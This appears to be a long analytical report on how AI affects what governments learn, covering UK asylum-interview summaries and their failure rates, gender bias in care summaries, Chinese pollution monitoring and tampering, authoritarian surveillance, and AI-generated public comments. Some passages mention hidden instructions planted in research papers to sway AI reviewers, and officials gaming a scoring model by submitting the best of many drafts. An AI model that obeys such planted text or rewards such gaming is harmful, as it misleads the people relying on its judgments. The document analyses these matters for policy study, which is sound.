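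### Which decisions can rest on the totals?

AI analysis can also help officials learn about concerns they didn't know the public had. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, asked 11 policy researchers to try a tool that finds themes in online discussions, and they saw it as a "quick, rough-and-ready input" to their work. Liu and colleagues then applied the method to millions of Reddit posts and 1,058 chatbot-conducted interviews about the economic effects of AI. It recovered many of the themes in authoritative policy reports and found newer concerns specific to particular communities.

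The totals from a consultation can also fairly be called "rough-and-ready". They reliably show which side most respondents are on and which complaints are common, provided that people wrote the responses themselves. Human analysts disagree too often to be much more precise. The Department for Transport already advises its staff to write that something was "a dominant view" and to avoid exact percentages, partly because people choose whether to respond. A minister who only has to decide whether to go ahead with a rule may need no more detail than that.

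A minister who has to decide whom to exempt needs to know why people object, and may need to hear from the five people whose businesses would close. The tools are most likely to lose these details, because the five may not have a theme of their own and the models may not choose their reason as the main one. The totals would not show that these people exist. An official who suspects they do can have a model search the responses for anyone who expects to close, then read what those people wrote. This is easier if the tool links each theme to the passages behind it.

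## What happens when officials decide on AI summaries of individual cases?

A tool that misreads one consultation response in ten may still rank the public's complaints correctly, because each mistake barely changes the totals. Errors don't average out this way when an official decides one person's asylum claim. If the summary of that person's interview leaves out an arrest, accurate summaries of other interviews don't make up for it.

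The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses two AI tools in asylum cases. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview for the official who will decide the claim. Asylum Policy Search answers officials' questions by finding and summarising the ministry's notes on conditions in other countries. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, reports that both tools run on GPT-4o, an outdated OpenAI model that Consult also used in 2025. The ministry gave the search tool to all asylum decision-makers in July 2025, and the summarising tool followed in April 2026.

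### What the pilot measured

Interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and officials often have to return to a case they have half forgotten. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of a summarising tool and a search tool between May and December 2024. Officials with the summarising tool logged 334 cases, and a comparison group without it logged 95. Those with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 percent) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Officials reported these times themselves, and the ministry chose the offices because they were available.

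In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) points out that officials saved those 23 minutes on reading transcripts, and concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This is a little too strong, because people read a long document faster when they already know its outline, and officials in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. But skipping pages would also have saved time, and the average doesn't show whether officials skipped pages or read them faster.

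Technical specialists checked each summary for accuracy before any official saw it, and withdrew 9 percent for being inaccurate or missing information. In a survey after the first phase, which only 26 users answered, 77 percent said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 percent thought they contained the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23 percent, or about six officials, were not fully confident in what they read.

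The ministry then reviewed a sample of decisions and found a similar proportion of good ones in both groups. It concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed decisions. But the specialists had already removed the summaries most likely to cause harm, so the pilot tested how officials decide with expert-approved summaries. The pilot was also so small that, even if the reviewers had examined all 429 logged cases, a difference of less than about 11 percentage points between the groups could easily have been due to chance.

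The reviewers' judgement was another weakness. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, examined how the ministry assesses its decisions. The inspection took place before the summarising tool's full rollout. Technical specialists assess officials' decisions, and senior caseworkers check some of those assessments. In the year to March 2025, which includes the pilot, the senior caseworkers found only 28 percent of the assessments they checked satisfactory. Assessments this unreliable could hide a real change in the quality of decisions.

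The summaries also lacked references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. An official who doubted a sentence in a summary had to search the transcript for the passage behind it. Some officials said the summaries saved them little time as a result.

### Forty-five failures among 203 summaries

The summarising tool became operational on 27 April 2026. The next day the immigration minister, Alex Norris, said in a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), that the tool cannot decide a claim and that officials are "required to read all evidence and case notes specific to the claimant". Regular quality checks also cover whether the official considered every document submitted in support of the claim.

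Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that officials do not have to check the AI's output against the original material. Both statements can be true, because an official may read the transcript and then write the decision from the summary without comparing the two. Illingworth reports that Anna Turley, Norris's successor, confirmed in August that the mandatory quality check does not cover the summary.

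Specialists at the ministry have separately checked 203 summaries since the rollout. Illingworth reports, from the ministry's replies to freedom of information requests, that 139 passed and 45 (22 percent) failed, which leaves 19 in neither group. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives the same failure rate. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the true rate probably lies between 16 and 28 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval). But civil servants call this kind of check "dip sampling", which need not be random. If the specialists picked cases that looked difficult, the rate for all summaries could be lower.

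Summaries that fail the first review, or that somebody flags, go to a second. The specialists have reviewed 56 of these and failed 30, or about 15 percent of the original 203. That 15 percent may be the better estimate of the failure rate if the second reviewers are more careful than the first.

Open Rights Group compares both figures with the pilot's 9 percent and concludes that the tool is doing worse in live use. That may be true, but the two tests used different standards. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. In live use, the ministry explained in September, a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency with the facts. An accurate but badly organised summary could fail the first criterion, yet might have passed in the pilot.

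The new standard is also weaker in one respect, because a summary cannot fail for a low relevance score on the marking form, which covers whether it left out the most important facts. Suppose a woman spends most of her interview describing a land dispute and mentions once that the police detained her for carrying leaflets. A summary that described the dispute accurately but omitted the detention could score well for consistency. It would pass unless the specialist decided that the omission made it useless for getting to know the case. Some of the omissions that matter most to claimants may therefore be missing from the 22 percent.

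Open Rights Group also reports that specialists checked 0.3 percent of the summaries produced between April and July, but that figure is uncertain. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, it comes from dividing the 203 checks by an estimated 70,000 cases that the ministry processed over four months. The ministry has not disclosed how many summaries it produced, and it used the tool for only a little over three of those months. If it produced 20,000 summaries, specialists checked about 1 percent.

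The missing total matters less for estimating the failure rate, because a random sample of 203 gives almost the same margin of error whether it comes from 7,000 summaries or 70,000. But checking a sample protects only the people whose summaries are checked. In the pilot, specialists read every summary before an official could use it, whereas now the official who decides the claim is usually the only person who might notice a mistake.

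Officials can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Even if they had used only 1,000 summaries, about 220 would have been poor at a failure rate of 22 percent. Officials either rarely noticed the problems that the specialists found or seldom reported them.

The search tool has even less supervision. Norris told Parliament in April that expert testing of it was continuing, but Turley confirmed in August that the testing had stopped. The tool does give references, and officials have to open the full country note before relying on it. In the pilot, 79 percent of survey respondents were confident that the tool represented the notes accurately, and 5 percent were not.

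### The claimant as a missing check

The claimant is the person most likely to spot an omission, because they know what happened and what was said in the interview. Claimants can correct the record of the interview, but they don't see the summary. Turley wrote in August that they are "not specifically told AI has been used in the consideration of their claim". The Home Office had said in an earlier written answer that it did not give claimants details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this.

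That policy made more sense when officials kept their notes in their heads or on private notepads. An AI summary is a document about the claimant that the ministry could show to the claimant's lawyer within minutes. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) argues that the ministry's use of the tools is probably unlawful. Among other things, it warns that denying claimants the chance to correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data could breach data protection law. Open Rights Group is a campaigning organisation that commissioned this advice, and a court might disagree with it.

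Outsiders have had trouble learning how the system works. Two members of Parliament asked eleven written questions, and the ministry refused some freedom of information requests. It has not published the prompts that tell the model what to include in a summary, and it released its data protection assessments with parts blacked out. It has not listed the tools in the government's public register of algorithms, though it told Illingworth's sources that the records "are being completed retrospectively". There will be no independent audit for now because, the ministry says, the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". The prompts are the kind of file that Weber wanted parliamentary committees to be able to send for.

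### Can the official be expected to catch mistakes?

The ministry's main defence is that a person makes every decision. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined this kind of safeguard in a 2022 article on 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the policies reassure the public about faulty tools and shift the blame for errors to front-line staff. Green wanted agencies to show that human oversight of a particular tool works before they use the tool.

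The Home Office pilot could have produced such evidence. The specialists had summaries they knew were faulty. The ministry could have given officials these summaries with transcripts from closed cases, so that no claimant was at risk, and counted how many faults they noticed. Instead, it interviewed officials, who said that the summaries had not influenced their decisions. People are unreliable judges of what influences their decisions, as the shoppers who chose stockings by their position showed.

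Not all experiments with officials support the idea that people defer to machines. In three experiments published in 2023, the last with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary after a recent Dutch scandal over an algorithm that helped to accuse innocent families of benefit fraud. In an earlier experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm.

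These experiments concern advice, and a summary may be harder to resist. An official can compare a recommendation to refuse a claim with the facts of the case and disagree, but an official who is given a summary takes the facts from it. If the summary omits the detention over the leaflets, the official can reason well and still reach the wrong decision. Even with the transcript at hand, the official might miss the omission, as the clinicians mentioned earlier often did.

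Asylum officials also work in conditions that make careful checking difficult, and an official who is behind on a target has an obvious reason to trust a clear two-page summary. In Tuckett's survey, 84 percent of decision-makers said that senior managers prioritised quantity over quality. The ministry raised its productivity targets in July 2025, when none of its main asylum offices was meeting its quality targets. Staff were leaving at a rate of 42 percent a year, typically after about 11 months in the job. Inspectors found that some staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot improperly in interviews and decision letters, although managers said they had dealt with these cases.

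The same inspection shows why the tool should not be compared with an ideal official. In the year to October 2025, only 54 percent of sampled decisions met the ministry's quality standard, against a target of 75 percent, and 6 percent were both unsatisfactory and wrong. (The ministry's own analysis put the first figure at 62 percent, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two.) Officials were missing important facts before the summarising tool arrived, and a good summary might have helped some of them. But a summary cannot supply answers to questions the interviewer never asked. Inspectors found officials asking claimants to keep their answers short, and more than three-quarters of those surveyed disagreed that two hours was enough for a thorough interview.

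### When the official remembers the interview

Many officials can check an AI summary against their own memory of the interview, which the reader of a consultation summary cannot do. About 73 percent of decision-makers in Tuckett's survey said they always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the official who conducts the interview also decides the claim. Such an official might notice at once that the summary had left out the police.

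This works only if reading the summary doesn't change what the official remembers. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that misleading information can alter people's memory of something they saw. In September 2026, Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno published an experiment on whether AI summaries have this effect, which SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes. Participants watched a 25-second animation of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign, depending on the version. A day or two later, they read a summary of the clip and took a short two-choice test.

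Among 328 participants, 83.6 percent of those whose summary named the correct sign remembered it correctly, compared with only 44.8 percent of those whose summary named the wrong one, slightly worse than guessing. Participants correctly remembered whether it was day or night 96.6 percent of the time, so they had not simply forgotten the clip.

The researchers had edited AI-written text to put the wrong sign into the misleading summaries, so the experiment shows how a particular mistake affects memory, not how often AI makes it. They tested that separately by having ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write 20 summaries of the clips, and 19 failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. The test used short animations and a single prompt, so it is weak evidence of how well a model summarises a written transcript.

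The memory result is more relevant to asylum cases, because officials who doubt a claimant's story often look for inconsistencies in details as small as the road sign, such as a date or the order of two arrests. Suppose a claimant said that soldiers came to the house in March, but the summary gives the month as May and a later document gives it as March. An official who now remembers hearing "May" may conclude that the claimant changed the story. Unlike the participants, the official can go back to the record, but may not do so without a reason to doubt a memory that agrees with the summary.

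### Differences that no single case shows

Even an official who compared every summary with its source would miss some faults. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) of the London School of Economics tested whether AI summaries describe men and women differently. Rickman took social workers' descriptions of older people's needs in a London borough and had a model rewrite each one with the person's sex changed, so that "Mrs Smith" with reduced mobility became "Mr Smith" with the same problem. Rickman kept the 617 pairs that matched closely. Four models then summarised both versions of each at six different lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

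Because the two versions contained the same facts, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences. Google's Gemma wrote more about men's physical and mental health, described their conditions more directly, and more often played down women's needs. In an example from *Sex and gender in digital mental health* (2026), Gemma kept the references to cognitive decline and fracture risk in the man's summary but described the same facts as emotional sensitivity and anxiety in the woman's.

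A social worker with only the woman's summary would probably see nothing wrong. Even one who compared it with the full record might think the slightly softer description was a reasonable choice of words. Someone could detect the pattern only by comparing hundreds of summaries with what the model writes when the same person is described as a man. Councils allocate care according to need, so a small difference in wording could affect who receives help, though Rickman did not test whether it does. Gemma and Llama 3 were small models from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

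The contrast between the two models suggests that a public body could run this test before choosing one. The test would be harder to run on asylum interviews. Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence because changing the person's sex would have changed the situation, and many asylum claims depend on such facts. Changing a claimant's nationality would also often change the legal merits of the claim. In its pilot, the Home Office found no significant differences in outcomes for the most common nationality, but it had too few cases to test the other characteristics fully.

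### Faster for whom?

The 23 minutes saved remain the best evidence that summaries help asylum officials, but the ministry has not shown that summaries improve decisions. Saving time on one task has also not yet been enough to speed up the process as a whole. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, Open Rights Group found that the ministry has made about 42 percent fewer initial decisions a month since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025. The average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29 percent. Staff losses, a change in the mix of claims or a new effort to improve quality could explain these changes, so the figures do not show that the tools slow officials down.

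Summaries help more where officials would otherwise read very little. An asylum official has to read the whole transcript anyway, so a summary adds no new facts and can distort the ones already there. But care records often span decades, and Rickman notes that people have come to avoidable harm when staff did not know about important details in them. A social worker with ten minutes before a visit will not read twenty years of notes. If a summary mentions a serious fall in 2012, the social worker learns of an event they might otherwise have missed and can open that entry to check it.

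## Does AI let central rulers see past their own subordinates?

The social worker who recorded a serious fall in 2012 probably had no reason to hide it, but a mayor may have a strong reason to hide a city's air pollution, because promotion can depend on the figures. A central ruler who relies on mayors for such information needs a way to get it without them. China's government found one in the 2010s, using automatic instruments and no AI.

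### What automatic air monitors revealed

China launched a "war on pollution" in 2013. Suspecting that local officials tampered with air readings, the central government automated the monitoring stations, switching cities over on different days. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) uses those dates to estimate how far the old figures had understated PM10, dust and soot particles small enough to inhale.

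They used regression discontinuity, which here means checking for a sudden jump in readings on the day a station switched to automated monitoring. If a station's readings average 80 in the weeks before the switch and 108 from the first day afterwards, the old readings were probably too low. Factories and traffic usually change a city's air gradually, and researchers can allow for the weather, so the air is unlikely to have become a third dirtier on the day a new machine started. Because the cities switched on different days, no single national event could explain all the jumps.

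Greenstone and colleagues repeated this for 654 stations and found that reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher. The stations were in 123 cities, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). The estimated change was positive in more than 70 percent of the cities and statistically significant in 33, which suggests that tampering was widespread. Technical differences between the old and new instruments would not easily explain why readings rose sharply in some cities and not at all in others.

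Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced these results and also examined satellite measurements of haze. Those showed no jump in the full sample and only a negligible one in part of it, so the air had hardly changed. But online searches for face masks tripled when the new readings appeared, which suggests that residents had learned something.

On this one question, Beijing could now learn more than before and check what it was told against satellite data, so this was a real case of a government regaining sight of its society. It was also an easy case, because the government wanted to measure a single physical quantity, engineers understood how the instrument could go wrong, and local officials found the readings harder to alter.

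### How cities got around the monitors

Some officials altered the readings anyway. Sixth Tone's *Xian Air Quality Station Accused of Tampering With Sensors* reports that odd readings in Xi'an made a national oversight body suspicious, and officials there were accused of covering sensors with cotton. Others sprayed water near the sensors. China had made such tampering a crime by the end of 2016, according to Caixin's *Nation Criminalizes Tampering with Air Pollution Data* (2016).

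That year the central government also took the stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. It paid the firms itself so that cities would not be paying their own inspectors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities paid the firms through other contracts instead. After the reform, the probability that a city had given another contract to the firm running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. Cities whose leaders were still young enough to be promoted accounted for the increase.

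After a city signed such a contract, its reported level of PM2.5, an even finer particle, fell by about 6 percent, but satellite estimates did not change. Fisman and colleagues found that polluters within 15 kilometres of a station became 44 percent less likely to face penalties for air pollution, compared with polluters farther away. They roughly calculate that the collusion cancelled 65 to 130 percent of any improvement the reform had brought in those cities.

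ABFER's *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* (2026), a discussant's conference slides on the work, raises some doubts. The local contracts were small, so it is not obvious why a firm would risk its much more important central contract to win them. And if polluters near the stations had an easier time, the satellites should perhaps have shown dirtier air there. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason why the stations' readings fell while the satellite estimates stayed flat.

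Even if Fisman and colleagues are right, the cities did not recover everything they had lost. The 6 percent fall is much smaller than the 35 percent jump that followed automation, although the two figures cover different particles and different groups of cities.

Officials can also exploit an accurate instrument without tampering with it if they know where it is. China's water-monitoring stations detect only pollution released upstream of them. The University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient* explains that local officials, whose promotion depended partly on the readings, were strict with polluters just upstream of the stations and lenient with those downstream.

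### Writing for the model

A language model that reads county reports is probably easier to mislead than a particle sensor, because the officials it helps to assess write the reports. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi describe how China's leaders judged provincial officials by figures such as economic growth. The officials learned to manipulate the figures, and the leaders looked for better ones. Farrell and Shalizi expect this pattern to continue if leaders judge their subordinates by AI-written reports, with officials writing for the model much as earlier officials prepared a village for an inspector's visit.

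This is an argument, not a measurement, but people in other fields already write for models. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers for AI reviewers to judge them favourably. An official could raise a report's score without hidden instructions. Suppose a model scores county reports out of 100, and its scores for different honest drafts of the same report have a standard deviation of 5 points. An official who generates 20 drafts, scores them with a similar model and submits the best one gains about nine points on average, without saying anything false or changing anything in the county.

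False reports are a more serious problem. During the famine of the Great Leap Forward, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, and the central authorities took grain based on a surplus that did not exist. More than 30 million people starved. A model that summarized every provincial report for Mao in 1959 would have repeated the exaggerated figures.

A model can help more if it compares the reports with records that the officials did not write. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who was then running a single province and later became China's premier, told the American ambassador that he looked at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans because the figures for economic output were "man-made". AI could make hundreds of such comparisons for every county and flag one that reported record output but used no more electricity and sent out fewer lorries than before.

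This works only while officials aren't manipulating the other records. If Beijing starts promoting officials whose counties use more electricity, some of them will waste electricity to raise the figure. It helps if officials don't know which records the model compares, but someone in the capital has to know. Farrell and Shalizi point out that a model's answer can change with the wording of the question, so bureaucrats with their own aims can influence the answer.

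### Complaints that go around the local official

People who suffer from a local official's decisions have less reason to flatter that official. Chinese citizens have long been able to petition higher authorities, but local officials have often used force to stop them, which also deprives the centre of information. Chinese cities also run a telephone hotline, 12345, which is harder to block. A language model could sort millions of calls by subject and place without relying on a district chief's summary. This may be the best opportunity to use AI to show a ruler what subordinates would prefer to hide.

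Chinese local governments already use language models for related work. In February 2025, Futian, a district of Shenzhen, announced 70 "digital employees", built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for tasks that included handling documents and directing residents' requests to the right department. This could save a lot of clerical work, but it doesn't show that anyone above the district learned more about it. Futian runs the system, and when a district controls both the complaints and the model that summarises them, higher officials can't treat the summaries as independent evidence, even if many residents call.

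A city government that keeps the recordings itself is in a better position. Beijing's leaders have used the hotline since 2019 to rank neighbourhood governments by how quickly they respond, whether they solve the problem and whether the caller is satisfied. The ranking gives officials a reason to fix broken lifts, but also to pester callers for good ratings. An auditor could detect the pestering by having a model compare the ratings with what callers said, then phoning some of them. But residents who report a broken lift may never use the hotline to complain about the party secretary.

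### What frightened people leave out

The political scientist Eddie Yang describes an "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. People who fear punishment keep quiet or use coded language, and censors delete much of what others say. Software trained on the remaining text has few examples of open dissent, and it can learn less about people as the government represses them more.

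Yang tested this on censorship in China. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell 2023) describes an early draft, in which Yang took 10 million posts from the social network Weibo and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. The experiment showed that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased. Accuracy fell more in political crises, when, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), people reveal what they really want. The software then has to classify opinions that were rare in its training data, just when the government most needs to recognise them. The *American Journal of Political Science* accepted the study for publication in 2026, with its main findings unchanged.

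Giving the software more posts from China barely helped, because those posts had the same gaps. Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved its accuracy significantly. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), Nathan Law, a former Hong Kong legislator and democracy activist, argues that foreign posts only partly fill these gaps, because people inside China use slang and wordplay that rarely appear abroad. He adds that censors still need people to judge ambiguous posts.

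Yang's experiment measures how well software finds posts to delete, not how well a ruler knows public opinion. Newer language models are also trained on text from all over the world, and they should be much better at recognising complaints that were not in their training data. That would help censors, but it would not reveal complaints that people never wrote down.

Suppose 60 percent of people in one province are unhappy with the government, but only one in 30 of them dares to say so online. In another province, 20 percent are unhappy and one in ten of them says so. In both provinces, 2 percent of people complain online. Even a model that interpreted every post correctly could not show which province was closer to revolt. The ruler needs another measurement, as with the two districts that shared a single total.

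Farrell notes that this is why authoritarian governments run opinion polls and keep the results to themselves. A frightened person may lie to a pollster, but researchers can make it safer to be honest. In a list experiment, half the respondents see a few harmless statements, and the other half see the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the party". Everyone says only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60 percent agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has revealed a personal answer. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported in 2024 that support for the party in China was above 90 percent when they asked directly, but between 50 and 70 percent when they used this method.

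A government can repress open dissent and still learn roughly how much dissent there is, if it gives up the chance to find out who the dissenters are. But people may not trust even a list experiment if they believe the state can identify them anyway, so a government that boasts about its all-seeing AI can make its own polls less reliable.

### A thousand organisers among ten million people

Security services often want to know who the dissenters are. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI leaves these services with a "calibration dilemma". A detector gives each person a score, and somebody has to decide what score makes someone a suspect. A low threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, whose treatment may turn them and their families against the government. Raising the threshold spares more innocent people but misses more opponents.

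The dilemma is severe because active opponents are rare. Suppose a region of 10 million people contains 1,000 protest organisers, and a detector flags 95 percent of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 950 organisers and about 100,000 other people, so more than 99 percent of its alarms will be false. If the police raise the threshold until it wrongly flags only one person in 10,000, false alarms will fall to about 1,000, but the detector might miss half the organisers.

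Better detection could change this arithmetic, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they conclude that no amount of computing power can. A detector that still caught 95 percent of organisers but wrongly flagged only one person in 100,000 would produce 950 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. The police could also run a second check on everyone the original detector flagged. If the second check had the same error rates as the original and its mistakes were unrelated, about 900 organisers and 1,000 other people would remain flagged. It would help much less if the two shared their mistakes, as AI models often do.

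Their point about adaptation is harder to answer. Once organisers work out what triggers the detector, they leave their phones at home or change their vocabulary. The detector then catches fewer of them but still flags ordinary people who don't know their behaviour looks suspicious. The government has to keep retraining the detector with few confirmed cases to use.

The same arithmetic affects a ruler who only wants to know how many organisers there are. If the error rates are known, an analyst can subtract the expected false alarms and estimate the number correctly. But if the detector wrongly flags 1.01 percent of people instead of the assumed 1 percent, the estimate doubles to about 2,000. Common conditions are much easier to measure. If 3 million of the 10 million people were behind on their rent, about 98 percent of those flagged by a detector with the original error rates would actually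 be behind. AI should therefore be better at showing a ruler that hardship is widespread than at finding a small conspiracy.

China's Covid controls show how false alarms can build up. Phone apps gave people a green, yellow or red health code, and a red one could confine them to their homes. Some people got red codes with no clear explanation or workable way to appeal. In November 2022, after nearly three years of restrictions, protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, and on 7 December the government abandoned most of the rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings between strict and loose control "threshold whiplash". The economy was also suffering, so faulty codes were at most part of the reason for the change.

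### Are autocrats better informed with AI?

In 2018, Harari argued that the wish to concentrate all information in one place was the greatest weakness of twentieth-century dictatorships, and that AI could turn it into an advantage. Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied in "Spirals of Delusion" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2022) that officials will distort any data that affects their careers, and that machine learning will add biases of its own. Democracies have this problem too, but journalists, courts and voters can expose a biased system. In an autocracy, the errors may keep reinforcing themselves.

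Suppose two districts have the same amount of discontent, but police happened to make 60 arrests in one and 40 in the other. A model trained on those arrests assigns 60 percent of the officers to the first district, where they again make 60 percent of the arrests, so the prediction looks correct every year. Someone could discover the mistake by sending equal numbers of officers to both districts, or by reading a newspaper from the second one if the government let it report discontent.

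Farrell later described the article's arguments as "plausibility claims", and some evidence supports the other side. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) pointed to autocracies that were using facial recognition and software that searches social media for signs of opposition. Kao, David Yang, Yuchtman and Martin Beraja found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests.

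These findings are compatible with "Spirals of Delusion", because a government can control people without understanding them. Cameras may keep protesters off the streets without showing why they were angry. If fewer people protest, the ruler also loses a sign that something is wrong. One reader of Farrell's essay objected that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without especially good data on what people think, and may not need it. The party may not need such data to stay in power, but it did need accurate information about the size of the harvest.

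In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex asked two leading scholars of Chinese censorship this question. Molly Roberts thought AI might ease the principal-agent problem in surveillance, since machines could do work that governments now entrust to people with their own motives. Jennifer Pan was unsure about the overall effect, because the models that help governments sort through information also produce far more of it.

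### What helps a regime to see

A ruler learns more when people can complain without being punished. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that large authoritarian states may need some uncensored information from institutions outside the government. In 2013, the political scientist Peter Lorentzen similarly suggested that Beijing tolerated small protests over matters such as unpaid wages partly because they showed where local officials were behaving badly. AI makes such tolerance more valuable because a government can now use it to read every complaint it permits.

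AI's usefulness to central rulers also depends on who can alter the records it reads. In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province could not withdraw their savings, and some planned to travel there to protest. Local officials reportedly stopped them by turning their health codes red. Anyone in Beijing who used the codes to follow the epidemic would have mistaken a banking scandal for a health risk, and a better model for reading the codes would not have helped.

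Censorship can also damage the reading tools. Pan told Truex that DeepSeek's chatbot had deleted her whole conversation about visiting the Great Wall when the subject turned to Mao Zedong. A ministry running its own copy of the model could leave out that filter, which is part of the public app. The text that models learn from is harder to replace. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained language software on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and on the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia. The two versions associated very different adjectives with ideas such as democracy and collective action. Switching to a foreign model may not solve this, since Yang warns in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that censorship and propaganda can also influence AI developed in democracies.

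Outsiders can find what a government has missed if it lets them see the records. Fisman and colleagues discovered the link between city contracts and cleaner readings by combining satellite data with a public database of government purchases. In 2024, China limited public access to that database to the most recent three years, so outside researchers can no longer look up the 2016 contracts there. Central officials presumably still can, but they may not think to check.

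## What can rulers see once the public writes with AI as well?

Members of the public, like local officials, can use AI to write what a government reads. Holly Wickens, a senior caseworker for a Labour member of the British Parliament, estimates that half the emails her office receives involve AI in some way. She told The Guardian, in a report summarised by the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), that the office received few such emails in 2024 but now receives a huge number, and that this made her work harder. Researchers at Berlin's Hertie School and two other organisations use the term "agentic flooding" for swamping public bodies with AI-written requests.

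Writing to an official used to take effort, so people who wrote probably cared about the problem, and their wording often revealed something about their lives. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists 50 kinds of effort that AI has reduced, including writing letters to politicians, comments on regulations and complaints. Officials can now learn less from such letters about who wrote them and how much the writers care.

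### When numbers stop measuring concern

Suppose a bank overcharges 100,000 customers. If a complaint takes an evening to write, perhaps 2 percent of them complain, and the regulator receives 2,000 letters. If a chatbot can write one in two minutes, perhaps 10 percent complain, and the regulator receives five times as many letters, although the bank has behaved no worse. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, reports an increase of this size at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, and attributes it to ordinary people using AI. The complaints may all be justified, but the regulator can't tell from the increase alone whether companies are treating their customers worse.

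People can also use bots to fake responses from the public. In 2023 the British health department consulted the public on smoking and vaping and received 118,756 responses. It identified 90,835 of them, or 76 percent, as the work of bots, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). If the department had counted every response, 81.3 percent of respondents would have appeared to oppose restrictions on disposable vapes. Without the bots, 79.6 percent supported restrictions. The department removed the fake responses and the ban went ahead.

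These bots were crude. They only ticked boxes, and all but two answered just three questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). The department said that fraudulent responses did not follow the route a person would take through the form, and often came in bursts from a few internet addresses. The Guardian called them AI bots, but the study does not identify the technology behind them. Bot Mutiny also could not check the department's classification, because the department refused to release the necessary data. A language model could have completed the whole form and written a different paragraph each time, which would have made the fraud much harder to spot.

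A case in Southern California did involve an AI product. In June 2025 the region's air quality agency considered a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech, found that more than 20,000 comments against the plan came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The board rejected the plan by seven votes to five, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*, so two members changing sides would have reversed the result. According to CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California attorney general* (2026), staff contacted a sample of the supposed writers, and at least three said they had not written the message or knew nothing of it. Their answers show that some comments were false, but not how many, and nobody has shown that the comments changed a member's vote.

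Counts of public comments could be misleading even without AI. Until September 2026, anyone commenting on the American government's regulations website could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its public total. In a test described in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) raised one count from 310 to over a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true number was about 164,000.

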